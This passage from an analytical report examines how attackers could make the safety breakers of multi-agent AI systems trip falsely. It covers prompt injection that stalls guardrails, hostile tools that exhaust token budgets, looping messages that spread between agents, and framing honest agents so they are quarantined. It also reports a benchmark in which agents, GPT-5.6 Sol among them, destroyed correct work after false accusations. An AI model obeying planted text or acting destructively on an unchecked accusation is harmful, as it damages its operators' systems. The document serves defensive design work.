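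The claim also assumes that a system must use the same default for every action. The shop could fail open for actions it can easily undo and fail closed for the rest. If the check timed out, the stock agent could still count parcels and the service agent could still draft a reply, but the payment agent would have to hold its payment. The attacker could still delay payments, but a late payment usually does less damage than an unreviewed one or a shop where every agent has stopped.

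This policy depends on classifying actions correctly. On the shopping site, it would have let the agent search and fill a basket but stopped it from placing the order. Typing in card details is harder to classify, because nobody can take them back if the page is hostile. Even a request to read a web page can leak private data in its URL. Somebody also has to set the categories beforehand, because a stalled guardrail can't classify actions.

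Anthropic and OpenAI already use the damage an action could do to decide whether it needs checking, but not to decide what happens if the check times out. Claude Code skips the classifier for file reads, which change nothing, and for edits inside the project, which developers can review through version control. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and it sends only requests to leave the sandbox to a separate reviewer. OpenAI designed the reviewer to block actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and says that most actions run without review and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the rest. Planted text can't delay the unchecked actions by stalling a check, but these systems rely on the sandbox or the version history to contain any mistakes among them.

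A guardrail that writes less can also be harder to stall. Claude Code's classifier first gives a single-token yes or no, and writes an analysis only if that first answer flags the action. An attacker would therefore have to get an action flagged before there was any analysis to prolong. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the first answer flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the analysis cut this to 0.4%.

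Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the web pages and files that the agent reads, so planted text has no direct route to it. Anthropic chose this design to defend against prompt injection, and found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. One drawback is that the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a name or a file path. The full classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. OpenAI's reviewer does receive tool outputs, so the route that Zhou and colleagues used remains open there, but only for actions that need a review.

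One of Zhou and colleagues' tests supports the case for short answers. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer, makes three checks per action, but its developers trained it to answer briefly. Planted text alone did little to slow it. The researchers slowed it down only when they also forced it to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which an outsider who can only publish text couldn't do. No one seems to have published a test of short answers, restricted reading and action-dependent defaults together.

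### Using up the budget

An attacker can also make an agent run up costs until a spending limit stops it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't target the guardrail. The attacker controls a tool that the agent uses through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. The attacker changes only the text that the tool shows the agent, which makes the agent call the tool repeatedly and write a lot each time. The tool finally returns the right result, and the agent usually completes its task.

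The tests covered six models and 464 requests from two collections. The attack multiplied the number of tokens written by between 66 and 658. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large went from 87 tokens per request to about 57,000. Llama-3.3-70B still completed 96% of its tasks on one collection, compared with 98% normally, so a customer might not notice anything wrong. A harmless job running on the same machines lost about half its speed. Safety monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, presumably because nothing in them looked dangerous.

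*Beyond Max Tokens* also tests limits on tokens and tool calls for each session. The limits capped the cost, but in most cases the attack still worked within them and used as much of the allowance as it could. The tests don't include a budget shared by several agents, so it is an inference that a breaker monitoring one would trip and stop every agent that drew on it.

Suppose the shop's four agents share two million tokens a day. Llama-3.3-70B normally used about 260 tokens per request, so the budget would cover about 7,700 requests. Under attack it used about 82,000, so the twenty-fifth request would exhaust the budget and stop the payment agent along with the agent that called the bad tool. With a limit of 10,000 tokens per request, the attacker would need 200 requests. As with the flood of junk orders, the breaker would be working correctly when it tripped.

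This attack requires control of a tool the agent trusts, which is harder to get than a place to post text. The experiments used a simulator, and each task needed only one tool, so token use in real systems may differ. Stalling a guardrail could use up the same budget without a hostile tool if the guardrail's tokens count towards it. On the shopping site, the checkout task used 168,045 guardrail tokens under attack, compared with an average of 793 per task on the clean site.

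### Blocking the agents without a breaker

Some attacks stop a group of agents without using its safety system. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a message that puts an agent into a repeating loop and gets it to pass the message on to its neighbours. The attack doesn't need to stall a guardrail or cross a threshold, because the agents themselves stop doing useful work.

The researchers tested the message on two open frameworks for multi-agent systems, AutoGen and Camel, and ran each configuration ten times. In groups of ten agents that shared a conversation, it blocked between 30% and 92% of them, depending on the model and framework. When agents could talk only along fixed links, the message was most effective in a star layout, where every agent connects to a central one, and blocked at least 92% of them. In these linked groups, its effect peaked after about four to eight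 turns.

Removing breakers would prevent forced trips, but it wouldn't help against CORBA. A breaker might even limit the attack by quarantining the first looping agent before it passed the message to the others. A breaker that relied on a general safety monitor would probably miss the attack, since the monitor the researchers tried intercepted it less than a quarter of the time. Counting repeated messages might work better, but then anyone who could make an agent repeat itself could also get it quarantined.

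## Can one agent get another quarantined?

One agent can probably get another quarantined, although no one seems to have published a direct test. Several defences for multi-agent systems isolate an agent because of the messages it sends to other agents, and an attacker who controls one agent can influence that evidence. In the shop, a hijacked stock agent could falsely report that the payment agent is paying fake invoices. It could also send the payment agent material odd enough to make that agent's own messages look suspicious. Either attack could get the payment agent quarantined while the hijacked stock agent keeps working.

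### How defences choose whom to isolate

Most current designs use the pattern of conversation to identify agents that may be compromised. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set out the approach that later papers build on. After each round of conversation, the program draws a graph in which every agent is a point and every message is a link from sender to receiver. It converts the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A graph neural network, which combines information about each point with information about its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The program cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags, so in the next round that agent can receive messages but not send them.

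The researchers trained the network on conversations in which they had chosen the attackers, so they could label every agent correctly. Cutting links often worked well. After three rounds in one star-shaped group running on DeepSeek-V3, 74% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers to common-sense questions without the defence, compared with 29% with it.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, a program that looks for attackers without using labelled attacks. It averages what all the agents say to find the theme of the conversation, then scores each agent by how far its replies, and the individual words in them, stray from that theme. This only works if most agents are honest, since otherwise the attackers would set the theme. XG-Guard cuts a suspect's links to other agents in both directions.

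Both programs wait until an agent has spoken, but *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before delivery. It simulates how the message would affect the group and flags it if the result differs too much from ordinary runs. It blocks flagged messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it asks the sender to rewrite it and leaves the sender connected. Shi and colleagues chose this because isolating an agent can disrupt the group's work, especially when that agent has a central role.

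*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates attackers from the agents they mislead. An agent counts as infected if the attacker doesn't directly control it and it gave an acceptable answer at first, but later gives a harmful or wrong one. INFA-GUARD replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, but it keeps an infected agent and only corrects its replies.

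*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace harm to its source. An inspector model follows suspicious messages from agent to agent, and another model judges whether the harm entered through a message, a tool, stored memory or the agent itself. PropGuard then repairs the material at the source and reruns the steps that depended on it. If the tracing is correct, an honest agent that repeats an attacker's falsehood would therefore stay in the group.

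### What wrongful isolation costs

None of these five papers gives a false-positive rate among its main results, so it is hard to know how often the programs isolate an honest agent. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in groups whose agents had different roles, but that figure doesn't show how many honest agents the program flagged. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through a tool, G-Safeguard raised the attack success rate in all four layouts tested, including from 17% to 25% in the star layout. Cutting off honest agents could produce that result, but Wang and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

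Pan and colleagues report that XG-Guard scored a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest agent between 87% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the attack and the layout. But XG-Guard also needs a cut-off, and in these tests it always flagged the three highest-scoring agents. Shi and colleagues, who reused the set-up, describe it as eight agents with three attackers. For each attacker it missed, XG-Guard therefore isolated an honest agent. With no attackers, the same rule would isolate three honest agents out of eight.

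SAIGuard comes closest to reporting a false-positive rate. In one set of memory attacks, 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.0% of the harmful ones. If three in eight messages were harmful, matching the proportion of attackers, these figures imply that it flagged about 1% of harmless messages. At that rate, a group of agents exchanging a thousand harmless messages a day would get about ten false flags. Rewriting ten messages would be a minor disruption, but quarantining an agent ten times a day would stop the group's work.

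An experiment by Yan and colleagues gives some evidence of how much work a group loses when a defence removes agents instead of repairing messages. When they replaced PropGuard's repair step with simple link-cutting, the share of tasks the group got right fell from 83% to 77% under prompt injection, from 97% to 87% under tool attacks, and from 93% to 85% under memory attacks. All the scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so there were probably sixty tasks per attack, which would make the gaps four to six tasks. The comparison also includes agents that should have been isolated, so it is an imperfect measure of how much wrongful isolation reduces performance.

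Isolating suspected agents sometimes does more harm than the attack. Zhou, Lu and colleagues compared two versions of a rival defence called AgentXposed, one that removes suspects and one that tries to redirect them by persuasion. On a set of maths problems, a group running on GPT-4o mini got 82% right with no defence, 75% when AgentXposed redirected suspects and 65% when it removed them. A group running on a larger Qwen model got 90% of the same problems right with either no defence or removal. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the GPT-4o mini group did slightly better with removal than with redirection.

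These tests probably understate the harm to a business. In most of them, every agent answers the same question and the majority answer wins, so losing one honest member rarely changes the result. The shop, however, has only one agent that can pay suppliers. INFA-GUARD's replacement step wouldn't solve this, because it copies the substitute's role, memory and tools along with its model. A copy of the stock agent couldn't pay anyone, and any agents waiting for the payment agent would stop too.

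### Two ways to frame an honest agent

No threat model or main experiment in the five papers includes an adversary who tries to make an honest agent look guilty. Their attackers want the group to reach a wrong answer or misuse a tool. In the closest test, by Shi and colleagues, an attacker alters an honest agent's message on its way to another agent, so the evidence points to the innocent sender. The group answered 89% of questions correctly with SAIGuard, which asked for a new message, and still reached 87% with XG-Guard, which isolates suspects. XG-Guard presumably cut off some innocent senders, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many.

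A false report is the more obvious way to frame an agent, and an attacker can simply file one if the breaker counts complaints. The five defences have no separate channel for complaints, but they all read the conversation, where a hijacked agent can post an accusation. PropGuard seems the most exposed because its language model judges each suspicious agent after reading the messages that agent received, which could include a persuasive false story.

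The other way is to change what the victim says. G-Safeguard calculates an agent's score partly from the messages it receives, so an attacker can affect the victim's score directly by writing to it. XG-Guard gives high scores to phrases such as "find the personal details". If the shop's service agent quoted a hostile message to warn the others, its warning would contain the same phrases. Attackers can also shift the theme, which XG-Guard calculates as an equally weighted average across agents, so three attackers in a group of eight supply three-eighths of it. An honest agent with a specialised job might already be some distance from that average.

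INFA-GUARD adds the risk of blaming an agent for misleading a neighbour when it didn't. Zhou, Lu and colleagues reason that a misled agent must have got the falsehood from a neighbour, so if one agent looks infected and none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the program either clears the agent or changes its verdict on the neighbours. This reasoning holds in their model, but the shop's service agent also reads messages from customers. If one of those messages misled it, INFA-GUARD might blame the order agent, which had only communicated with it.

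Of these designs, PropGuard's tracing deals best with planted material, but an attacker could try to exploit it. PropGuard treats a harmful step as the source if no earlier harmful step led to it. Suppose the stock agent sends a delivery note that looks harmless but causes the payment agent to write something alarming. The payment agent's step would be the first to look wrong, so PropGuard would identify that agent as the source, though the result would be a repair rather than a quarantine.

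### When the accusation itself does the damage

A false accusation can cause harm even if no breaker trips. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when wrongly blamed for a fault. Its benchmark has 365 tasks in six domains. In each task, the agent has either just finished a piece of work or inherited it with a record of why it was done that way, and the work is verifiably correct before the accusation arrives. The accuser doesn't propose a fix. The facts that would disprove the accusation are on a system the agent can't reach, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

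In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault and tells the agent to fix it. The setting is correct, and the site would lose its encrypted connection without it. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed sixty connections to the site, which all succeed if the agent keeps the setting and all fail if it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate was available and removed the setting anyway.

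Across 14 models working in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking deserves some caution because Claude Fable 5 wrote the tasks (with human reviewers) and Claude Code is Anthropic's product. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in the four agent programs researchers tried it in, so Claude Code doesn't explain that model's result.

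Weaker models mostly accepted the accusation and acted on it. Stronger models caused damage less often, but when they did, they had usually first found and cited the evidence in favour of the work. Where the accusation appeared also mattered. When it was in the project's standing instructions, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs.

The study tested single agents accused by colleagues, managers or documents, so it doesn't show how agents respond to accusations from other agents. If they respond similarly, a false report could lead an agent to cause a real fault and be quarantined for it. For example, the stock agent tells the payment agent that its supplier records are wrong, the payment agent "corrects" them, and payments start to fail. A breaker that monitors failed payments then trips because of a fault the payment agent did introduce. An investigator who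 looked only at the failures would blame the payment agent.

Mao and colleagues also tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without any safeguards, the two models damaged work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring them to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed cut it to 11.9%. Applying that block only when the recent conversation seemed to contain a false confession or a failure to use the evidence cut it to 10.8%, the lowest rate. All the accusations in the benchmark were false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have scored perfectly. The safeguards might make agents slower to fix real mistakes.

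### What older systems ask of an accuser

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies networks in which a machine can't tell whether a silent neighbour has crashed or is only slow. It judges a failure detector by its completeness, which means eventually suspecting every crashed machine, and its accuracy, which limits how often it suspects a working one. A detector that permanently suspects every machine is complete but useless. The attack success rates in the five agent papers mostly reward completeness, and the missing false-positive rates would measure accuracy in this sense.

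Chandra and Toueg also showed how to spread suspicion. Each machine regularly sends its list of suspects to the others, which add those names to their own lists. A machine removes a name when it hears from the suspect. This is safe in their setting because machines can crash but never fabricate reports. If one did, a single false report would put a working machine on every list. That machine could clear itself by sending a message, and in their design it keeps working while under suspicion. Quarantine removes both protections because it stops the agent's work and cuts the links it would use to answer.

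PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel described in 2007, deals with machines that lie. Every machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, with signatures that make later changes detectable. Other machines act as witnesses, rerunning the log through a correct copy of the software and checking that the software produces the same messages. If it doesn't, the log is evidence that anybody can check, so nobody has to trust the accuser. An honest machine can always answer a false accusation by producing its log.

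This would help a framed agent considerably. If the stock agent claimed that the payment agent had paid an invoice twice, the log would show whether it had. If the stock agent had sent misleading material, the log would contain it with the stock agent's signature. But PeerReview relies on software always giving the same output for the same input, and a language model's output is usually partly random. A witness could still check the parts that follow fixed rules, such as whether the payment agent had a signed delivery confirmation before it paid. It couldn't verify a vaguer complaint that an agent was "behaving oddly", and a breaker that requires evidence might reasonably ignore such complaints.

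Clulow and Moore proposed a harsher rule in *Suicide for the Common Good* (2006), for networks of devices with no central authority. A device can expel another without evidence or a vote, but it must give up its own credentials in the same message. An attacker who controls two devices can therefore remove at most two honest ones. The rule suits a large group of interchangeable devices, but in the shop, a truthful accusation by the payment agent would stop two of the four agents, including the only one that can pay suppliers. A smaller penalty, such as losing the right to report for a week, might suit agents better, though it would deter less.

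### How many reports should it take?

A simpler protection is to require reports from several agents before a quarantine. Suppose a system has 12 agents, 2 of which are working together for an attacker, and call the number of reports needed *q*. The two colluders can always supply two reports, so *q* must be more than 2 to stop them from framing someone on their own. But a real fault must also be able to attract *q* honest reports, because the colluders may stay silent. If *h* honest agents can observe a given peer, the requirement is

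2 < *q* ≤ *h*

In a well-connected system *h* could be as high as 9 or 10, but most agents talk to only a few others, so suppose that 4 honest agents observe any given peer. With *q* = 2, the colluders can quarantine any honest agent, and eventually all ten. With *q* = 3, they fall one report short, while a real fault can still attract four reports. With *q* = 6, the honest observers can never quarantine anyone by themselves. If an honest agent breaks down, the colluders can decide whether it goes into quarantine by adding or withholding their two reports. If one of the colluders is faulty, it can face at most five reports, so it can never be quarantined.

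That leaves 3 or 4, and the choice depends on how often honest agents make mistakes. As an invented example, suppose each observer notices a real fault 80% of the time and wrongly reports a healthy peer 5% of the time, independently of the others. Both colluders report their victim and hope that enough honest observers report it by mistake to reach the threshold.

| Reports needed | Chance that framing a given agent succeeds | Chance that a real fault leads to quarantine |
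|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 97% |
| 3 | 19% | 82% |
| 4 | 1% | 41% |
| 6 | almost 0% | 0% |

With *q* = 3, the colluders need only one honest mistake. If they tried each of the ten honest agents once, they could expect to remove about two. With *q* = 4 they would rarely succeed, but more than half of real faults would go unpunished. Letting more honest agents observe each peer would ease the problem, although it would also create more chances for mistakes. (Voting among independent monitors involves a similar calculation.)

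The table also assumes that the colluders only submit false reports. If they feed the victim material that makes its output look abnormal, the honest observers will report what they see, and the 5% error rate could rise towards the 80% detection rate. No value of *q* prevents this. A quorum protects only against false reports, so it also needs a way to trace who supplied the material, such as PeerReview's logs or PropGuard's tracing.

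A quorum offers no protection if attackers can easily create new identities. Many agents can start new agents, and if each newcomer may file reports, two colluders can quickly become four. That is enough to frame any agent at *q* = 4, the highest threshold at which four honest observers can still act. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Requiring agents to give up an identity for each accusation also fails, because an attacker can create another.

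Setting the threshold as a share of the population makes things worse. Suppose a quarantine needs reports from a third of all agents, which is 4 out of 12. If the attacker adds one new agent, the threshold rises to 5, and four honest observers can no longer quarantine anyone, even if the new agent never files a report. With three new agents, the attacker has 5 reporters in a group of 15 and can get any agent quarantined with false reports.

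The count therefore has to depend on something the attacker can't easily produce. The operator could register each agent that may file reports, and allow that agent and any agents it starts only one report between them. An attacker would then have to hijack another registered agent to gain another report, which is much harder than starting a new agent. This works less well in an open market like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe, where agents belong to many owners and somebody would have to check that the owners are different people.

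## How far does one halt spread?

One halt may stop a single agent or almost a whole system. Its reach depends on which agents need the halted agent's output, how much spare capacity the others have, and how similar they are. In the shop, halting the stock agent also stops payments, which depend on its delivery confirmations. If the shop had ten service agents instead of one, quarantining three would send their customers to the other seven, which might be overloaded. And if all ten used the same model and the same guardrail, one message could trip the breaker on every agent that read it. In each case, the attacker has to work to cause only the first few trips.

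### Agents that need the halted agent's output

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a rule for banks that run many agents. The bank charts which agents use the output of which others. When an agent fails a safety test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, however many steps away. Those agents may be working from corrupted data even if they pass their own tests.

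In a simulation of the rule on 17 invented agents with 15 links between them, the agent that coordinates trades was made to fail. The rule blocked the six agents that depend on the trading agent's output, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. A monitor of position limits and a calculator of exposure to trading partners use that output directly. The limit monitor supplies an agent that warns of breached limits and another that retrieves internal data. The exposure calculator supplies a reference look-up agent, and the warning agent supplies one that formats reports.

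The paper reports only this failure, but the same links show what would happen if a different agent failed:

| Agent that fails | Others blocked | Still running |
|---|---|---|
| Trade coordinator | 6 | 10 |
| Credit decision agent | 4 | 12 |
| Portfolio risk agent | 4 | 12 |
| Capital reporting agent | 3 | 13 |
| Document indexer | 0 | 16 |

On average, a failure in one of the 17 agents would block about 1.5 others. An attacker could cause more spread than a designer planning for random faults would expect, because the attacker can target the trade coordinator, whose failure would block about four times as many agents as the average.

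Fewer agents are blocked if some can work with either of two suppliers. The warning agent uses both the limit monitor and the portfolio risk agent, and the report formatter uses both the warning agent and a document classifier. If each could work with just one of its suppliers, the trade coordinator's failure would block four agents instead of six. If only the warning agent could do so, the number would still be four, because the formatter would still have both its suppliers. If only the formatter could do so, the number would be five. If the warning agent could work with either supplier, an attacker trying to block it through its suppliers would have to stop both.

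The warning agent probably couldn't switch between its two suppliers, because they seem to provide different information. Without the limit monitor, it might miss a breach. The formatter could more easily produce a report with one part marked as missing. Switching also wouldn't remove bad data that an agent had already received. Still, a designer can avoid treating optional suppliers as essential. AWS similarly advises that a failure may spread further if health checks, the automatic tests that decide whether a server stays in use, include a dependency the service could do without.

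These numbers come from simulating a rule, not from measuring deployed agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, so the simulation couldn't have given any other result. A real agent might carry on for an hour with stored data, or stop because of a dependency missing from the chart. Loops would also increase the reach, because if several agents depend on one another in a circle, a failure in one blocks all of them by the next round.

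Narayanan and Nagaraj also describe a monitor that compares a running agent's recent reasoning with a record of approved reasoning. A large enough departure triggers a quarantine, and the block spreads downstream. A smaller departure only calls for human review, but it also leads to quarantine if nobody resolves it in time. The limit for the riskiest agents is two days, and once quarantined they need at least 500 new sample runs before they can return to work. Narayanan and Nagaraj consider an attacker who keeps an agent's departure below the threshold, but not one who deliberately pushes it above. In the simulated bank, an attacker who could push the trade coordinator over the threshold would stop seven agents until the retesting was finished.

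### Agents that take over the work

Interchangeable agents don't need one another's output, but they share the work. Suppose ten agents each run at 80% of capacity, so together they carry eight agents' worth of work. If an attacker gets two quarantined, the other eight run at 100%. If the attacker gets three quarantined, the remaining seven would have to run at 114%, so work piles up and delays grow. If the breakers monitor delays, the overload will eventually get another agent quarantined without further action by the attacker. The remaining six then have 133% of the work they can do, which causes further trips.

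The way a system assigns work can make this worse. Cui, summarising an article by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek, notes that many load balancers (programs that divide requests among servers) favour the server with the fewest requests in progress. A broken server that rejects requests quickly can therefore receive more of them than a healthy one. An agent with an open breaker also rejects work immediately, so a dispatcher that doesn't account for open breakers may keep sending it tasks while working agents have room for them.

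AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes how overload can spread across three servers. One fails its health check, so Route 53, the service that directs traffic, sends everything to the other two. If they can't handle the extra load, they fail too. Route 53 then goes back to using all three, because it treats every server as healthy when all of them look unhealthy.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a real case of health checks removing working equipment. The October 2025 outage began with a software fault, not an attack, in a database service that many other AWS services depend on. During the recovery, AWS brought new servers into use before their network settings had fully reached them. Some load balancer health checks then failed even though the equipment was healthy, so the system kept removing equipment after a failed check and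 restoring it after the next successful one.

This switching overloaded the health-check system. Checks ran late, which set off an automatic rule that moved traffic away from whole zones, the separate groups of data centres in a region. Customers whose load exceeded the remaining capacity saw more connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, but the errors continued until engineers switched off the automatic rule at 9:36 am. All the healthy equipment then returned to service. The rule stayed off for about four and a half hours.

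AWS therefore confirms that false readings removed healthy capacity and sometimes left too little. It doesn't report that the overloaded equipment then failed its own checks, so the case supports only part of the sequence in the ten-agent example. An outsider would have struggled to fake those readings because the checks ran inside AWS, whereas a guardrail that reads customers' messages is much easier to reach.

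The same outage shows why restarting everything at once is risky. The database recovered at 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages AWS's physical servers then tried to renew its connections with a huge number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the managing machines, and the connections weren't all restored until 5:28 a.m. If the shop released all its quarantined agents into a day's backlog, the delay breakers might trip again, even with the attacker gone.

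### How many agents should a breaker remove at once?

An obvious protection is a cap on how many agents a breaker may quarantine automatically. If *n* agents normally run at load *u* and the breaker removes *k* of them, the load on each remaining agent is

*nu* ÷ (*n* − *k*)

To keep that at or below a safe maximum *m*, the cap must satisfy

*k* ≤ *n*(1 − *u* ÷ *m*)

With ten agents at 80% load and a maximum of 100%, the cap is two. Agents at 100% can't absorb a brief rise in work, so a designer might choose a maximum of 90%, which lowers the cap to one. The table uses 90%.

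| Normal load | Load with 1 removed | Load with 2 removed | Load with 3 removed | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 63% | 71% | 4 |
| 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 3 |
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 2 |
| 80% | 89% | 100% | 114% | 1 |
| 90% | 100% | 113% | 129% | 0 |

A cap on automatic quarantines set for an ordinary day would be too high on the busiest shopping day, when a rival has most to gain from an outage. The shop could recalculate the cap as the load changes, but an attacker can raise the load with junk orders. At 90% load the breaker couldn't quarantine any agent automatically, so an attacker who had hijacked one of the shop's agents could use junk orders to keep that agent running.

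After its outage, AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks move traffic between zones, but it doesn't give the figure. Its load balancers already have a cruder protection. If every server fails its check at the same time, the load balancer sends traffic to all of them anyway, according to AWS's *Health checks for your target groups*.

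When every server fails its health check, treating them all as healthy is reasonable, because a server may fail the check and still be able to answer users, and a request to a broken one usually just produces an error. An agent that fails a safety check might instead send money to a thief. If every agent had been hijacked, the same rule would put them all back to work.

The same difference leads to the main objection to a cap, that a real infection may require the breaker to remove more agents than the cap allows. In their survey of agent security, Zhang and colleagues list harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent among the threats that fixing individual agents cannot resolve. The looping message in *CORBA* spread this way.

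Suppose a harmful message has reached four of the ten agents by the time the breaker detects it, and each infected agent infects one more every minute. If the breaker can quarantine at most two agents, two infected agents stay in service. They become four after one minute and eight after two, which is every agent outside quarantine. Removing all four at the start would end the infection but leave the other six agents with 133% of the work they can do. If the agents can make payments, the overload is the better outcome, because delayed work can usually be finished later.

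So the cap should limit what the breaker does by itself, while a person can go beyond it immediately. That still leaves a delay, and a fast infection could use it. The shop could reduce the need for a cap by turning work away. With four agents gone, the other six could stay at 80% if the shop accepted only 60% of its usual work. AWS plans something similar for part of its own system, limiting incoming work according to the length of the queue. The attacker would still cause delays for 40% of the work, but overload wouldn't stop the remaining agents. (Narrower responses than a full quarantine would also help, since an agent that loses only its payment tool can keep answering customers.)

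### Agents that trip together

Spare capacity doesn't help much if the same input stops the spares too. Suppose a shop keeps three copies of its service agent, and each trips its breaker on one message in a hundred. If the trips were independent, all three would trip on about one message in a million. But copies with the same model, guardrail and instructions tend to make the same mistakes, so all three could trip on close to one in a hundred. An attacker can look for such a message beforehand.

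The message can trip all the copies even if they read it at different times. If the first agent trips its breaker while handling a customer's complaint, a dispatcher may pass the complaint to a second agent, which reads the same text and trips too, and then to a third. A rule meant to ensure that the job gets finished would expose the whole group to one hostile document. The dispatcher could avoid this by holding back any task that has just tripped a breaker, though this would delay some harmless tasks.

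Using different models might help more than adding copies of the same one, depending on the attack. The text that fooled Llama Guard 3 almost never worked on GPT-4o, but the stalling text from *From Shield to Target* worked on every model tested. A second model could therefore keep working after an attack fools the first, but a document that stalls the first could stall the second too.

Agents can also halt for a shared reason that doesn't involve text. Under the rules in *Recursive Governance*, when a provider releases a new version of a language model, the bank immediately suspends the affected agents until they pass new tests. If all 17 agents used that model, one release would stop the whole bank. The chart of who supplies whom wouldn't show this risk, because its 15 links don't include a model shared by every agent.

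In December 2025, a shared condition overwhelmed a safety check on Waymo's robotaxis, again by accident. A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a burst, replies fell behind, and some cars waited in the road. The waiting cars were failing closed, much like an agent that can't act until a shared guardrail responds.

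Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, not only those where a car was waiting for an answer about a dark signal. Waymo says the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above normal, and that it suspended the service at about 5:55.

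The stoppages also affected other people, according to city records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car was in the way of an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides didn't quickly clear the streets.

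The event that stopped the cars also slowed their recovery, because the hotline was one of the ways to get a stopped car moved and callers faced long waits. At a public hearing described by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to first responders. Something similar could happen in the shop if one hostile document tripped many agents and the same two employees had to review every case.

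Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how close it was to its limit beforehand. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, which made the cars depend on one another in a way their separate designs may not have allowed for. He also speculates that a poor system for ordering requests could have caused longer delays than the worker shortage alone. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

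Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. A rule that works with fifty cars can overwhelm a support team when eight hundred follow it at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but all the cars in a region rely on the same marker, so a mistaken one would affect them all.

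An attacker could halt many AI agents with a single web page or document that they all read, which is much easier to arrange than a power cut that stops a fleet of cars. How many agents would stop depends on whether they all react to it in the same way and need the same people or guardrail to let them continue.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a more recent stoppage, in which more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped, some in the middle lanes of fast roads. Police attributed this to a "system malfunction" but gave no details, and nobody has publicly established whether the stops had a common cause. The cars might have shared a faulty component, lost contact with a central service or obeyed a safety rule, and each would call for a different defence.

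## How sensitive should a breaker be if attackers can set it off?

An attack is a reason to make a breaker less sensitive only if the higher threshold would make the attack take more resources than it is worth. If the attacker can still trip the breaker, raising the threshold just lets more real dangers through. A short calculation can distinguish these cases.

### Balancing false trips and missed dangers

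When nobody is attacking the breaker, the average cost of running one agent for an hour is

cost = (1 − *p*)·*a*·*D* + *p*·*b*·*L*

where *p* is the chance of a real danger in that hour, *a* is the false-positive rate, *b* is the miss rate, *D* is the cost of one trip and *L* is the loss from a missed danger. The first term is the cost of false trips and the second is the cost of missed dangers. Making the breaker more sensitive raises *a* and lowers *b*.

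Suppose a real danger arises in the shop once in 100,000 agent-hours (*p* = 0.00001), or about once every three years for four agents running day and night. A trip costs $500 in lost work, and a missed danger costs $1,000,000. These numbers and the error rates of the three settings below are invented. With no breaker, the average loss would be $10 per agent-hour.

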